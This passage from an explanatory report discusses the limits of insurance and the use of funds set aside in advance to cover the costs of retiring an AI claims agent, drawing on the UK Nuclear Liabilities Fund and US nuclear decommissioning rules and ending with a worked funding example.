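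Insurance bounds the cost of an incident only while the policy pays and the premium stays the same. The insurer can raise the price after a claim, exclude certain kinds of AI failure or limit the payout. Insurance also doesn't cover the cost of a high flag rate, since reviewing cases is an ordinary running cost. It transfers the cost of an incident to the insurer, so society as a whole still bears it.

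### Funds set aside in advance

Some costs come after a system stops earning money, when its owner may have no income or may no longer exist. Nuclear operators face this problem on a large scale, so several countries require them to set money aside for dismantling their plants.

Britain created the Nuclear Liabilities Fund in 1996 to decommission eight power stations. *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (National Audit Office, 2022) reports that the fund held £14.8 billion in March 2021, while the estimated cost was £23.5 billion. Much of the work lies decades ahead and the fund can grow in the meantime, so these figures aren't directly comparable. If the fund paid nothing out and earned 2% a year above inflation, it would reach £23.5 billion in about 23 years. But the estimated cost had almost doubled in real terms since 2004–05, and most of the fund's money was in a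 government account with low returns.

The government had to add £5.1 billion to the fund in 2020. The fund then asked for another £5.6 billion, mainly because its corporation tax rose, and taxpayers paid that too. One station also closed earlier than planned because of a fault in its reactor core, which could add between £0.5 billion and £1.0 billion.

By March 2025 the Nuclear Liabilities Fund had about £20.7 billion and had paid out £2.4 billion since it began, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). The fund had money when the stations began to close in 2021, but about a third of it came from a government payment the year before. The fund has no direct control over the cost of the work, and a state guarantee covers any shortfall. In July 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury* (2026) referred to a decision to stop funding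 decommissioning in advance.

A fund therefore protects against an owner that runs out of money, but not against a bad estimate. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum amount for each plant and requires a report on the funding every two years. If a report shows a shortfall, the operator must correct it by the next report.

The insurer could set up a small version of the same arrangement for the claims agent, paying $20,000 a year into an account to cover the expected $100,000 cost of retiring it. If the insurer discovered after three years that retirement would cost $200,000, it would have $60,000 and would need to add $70,000 in each of the last two years. If it discovered this only when it switched the agent off, it would be $100,000 short.
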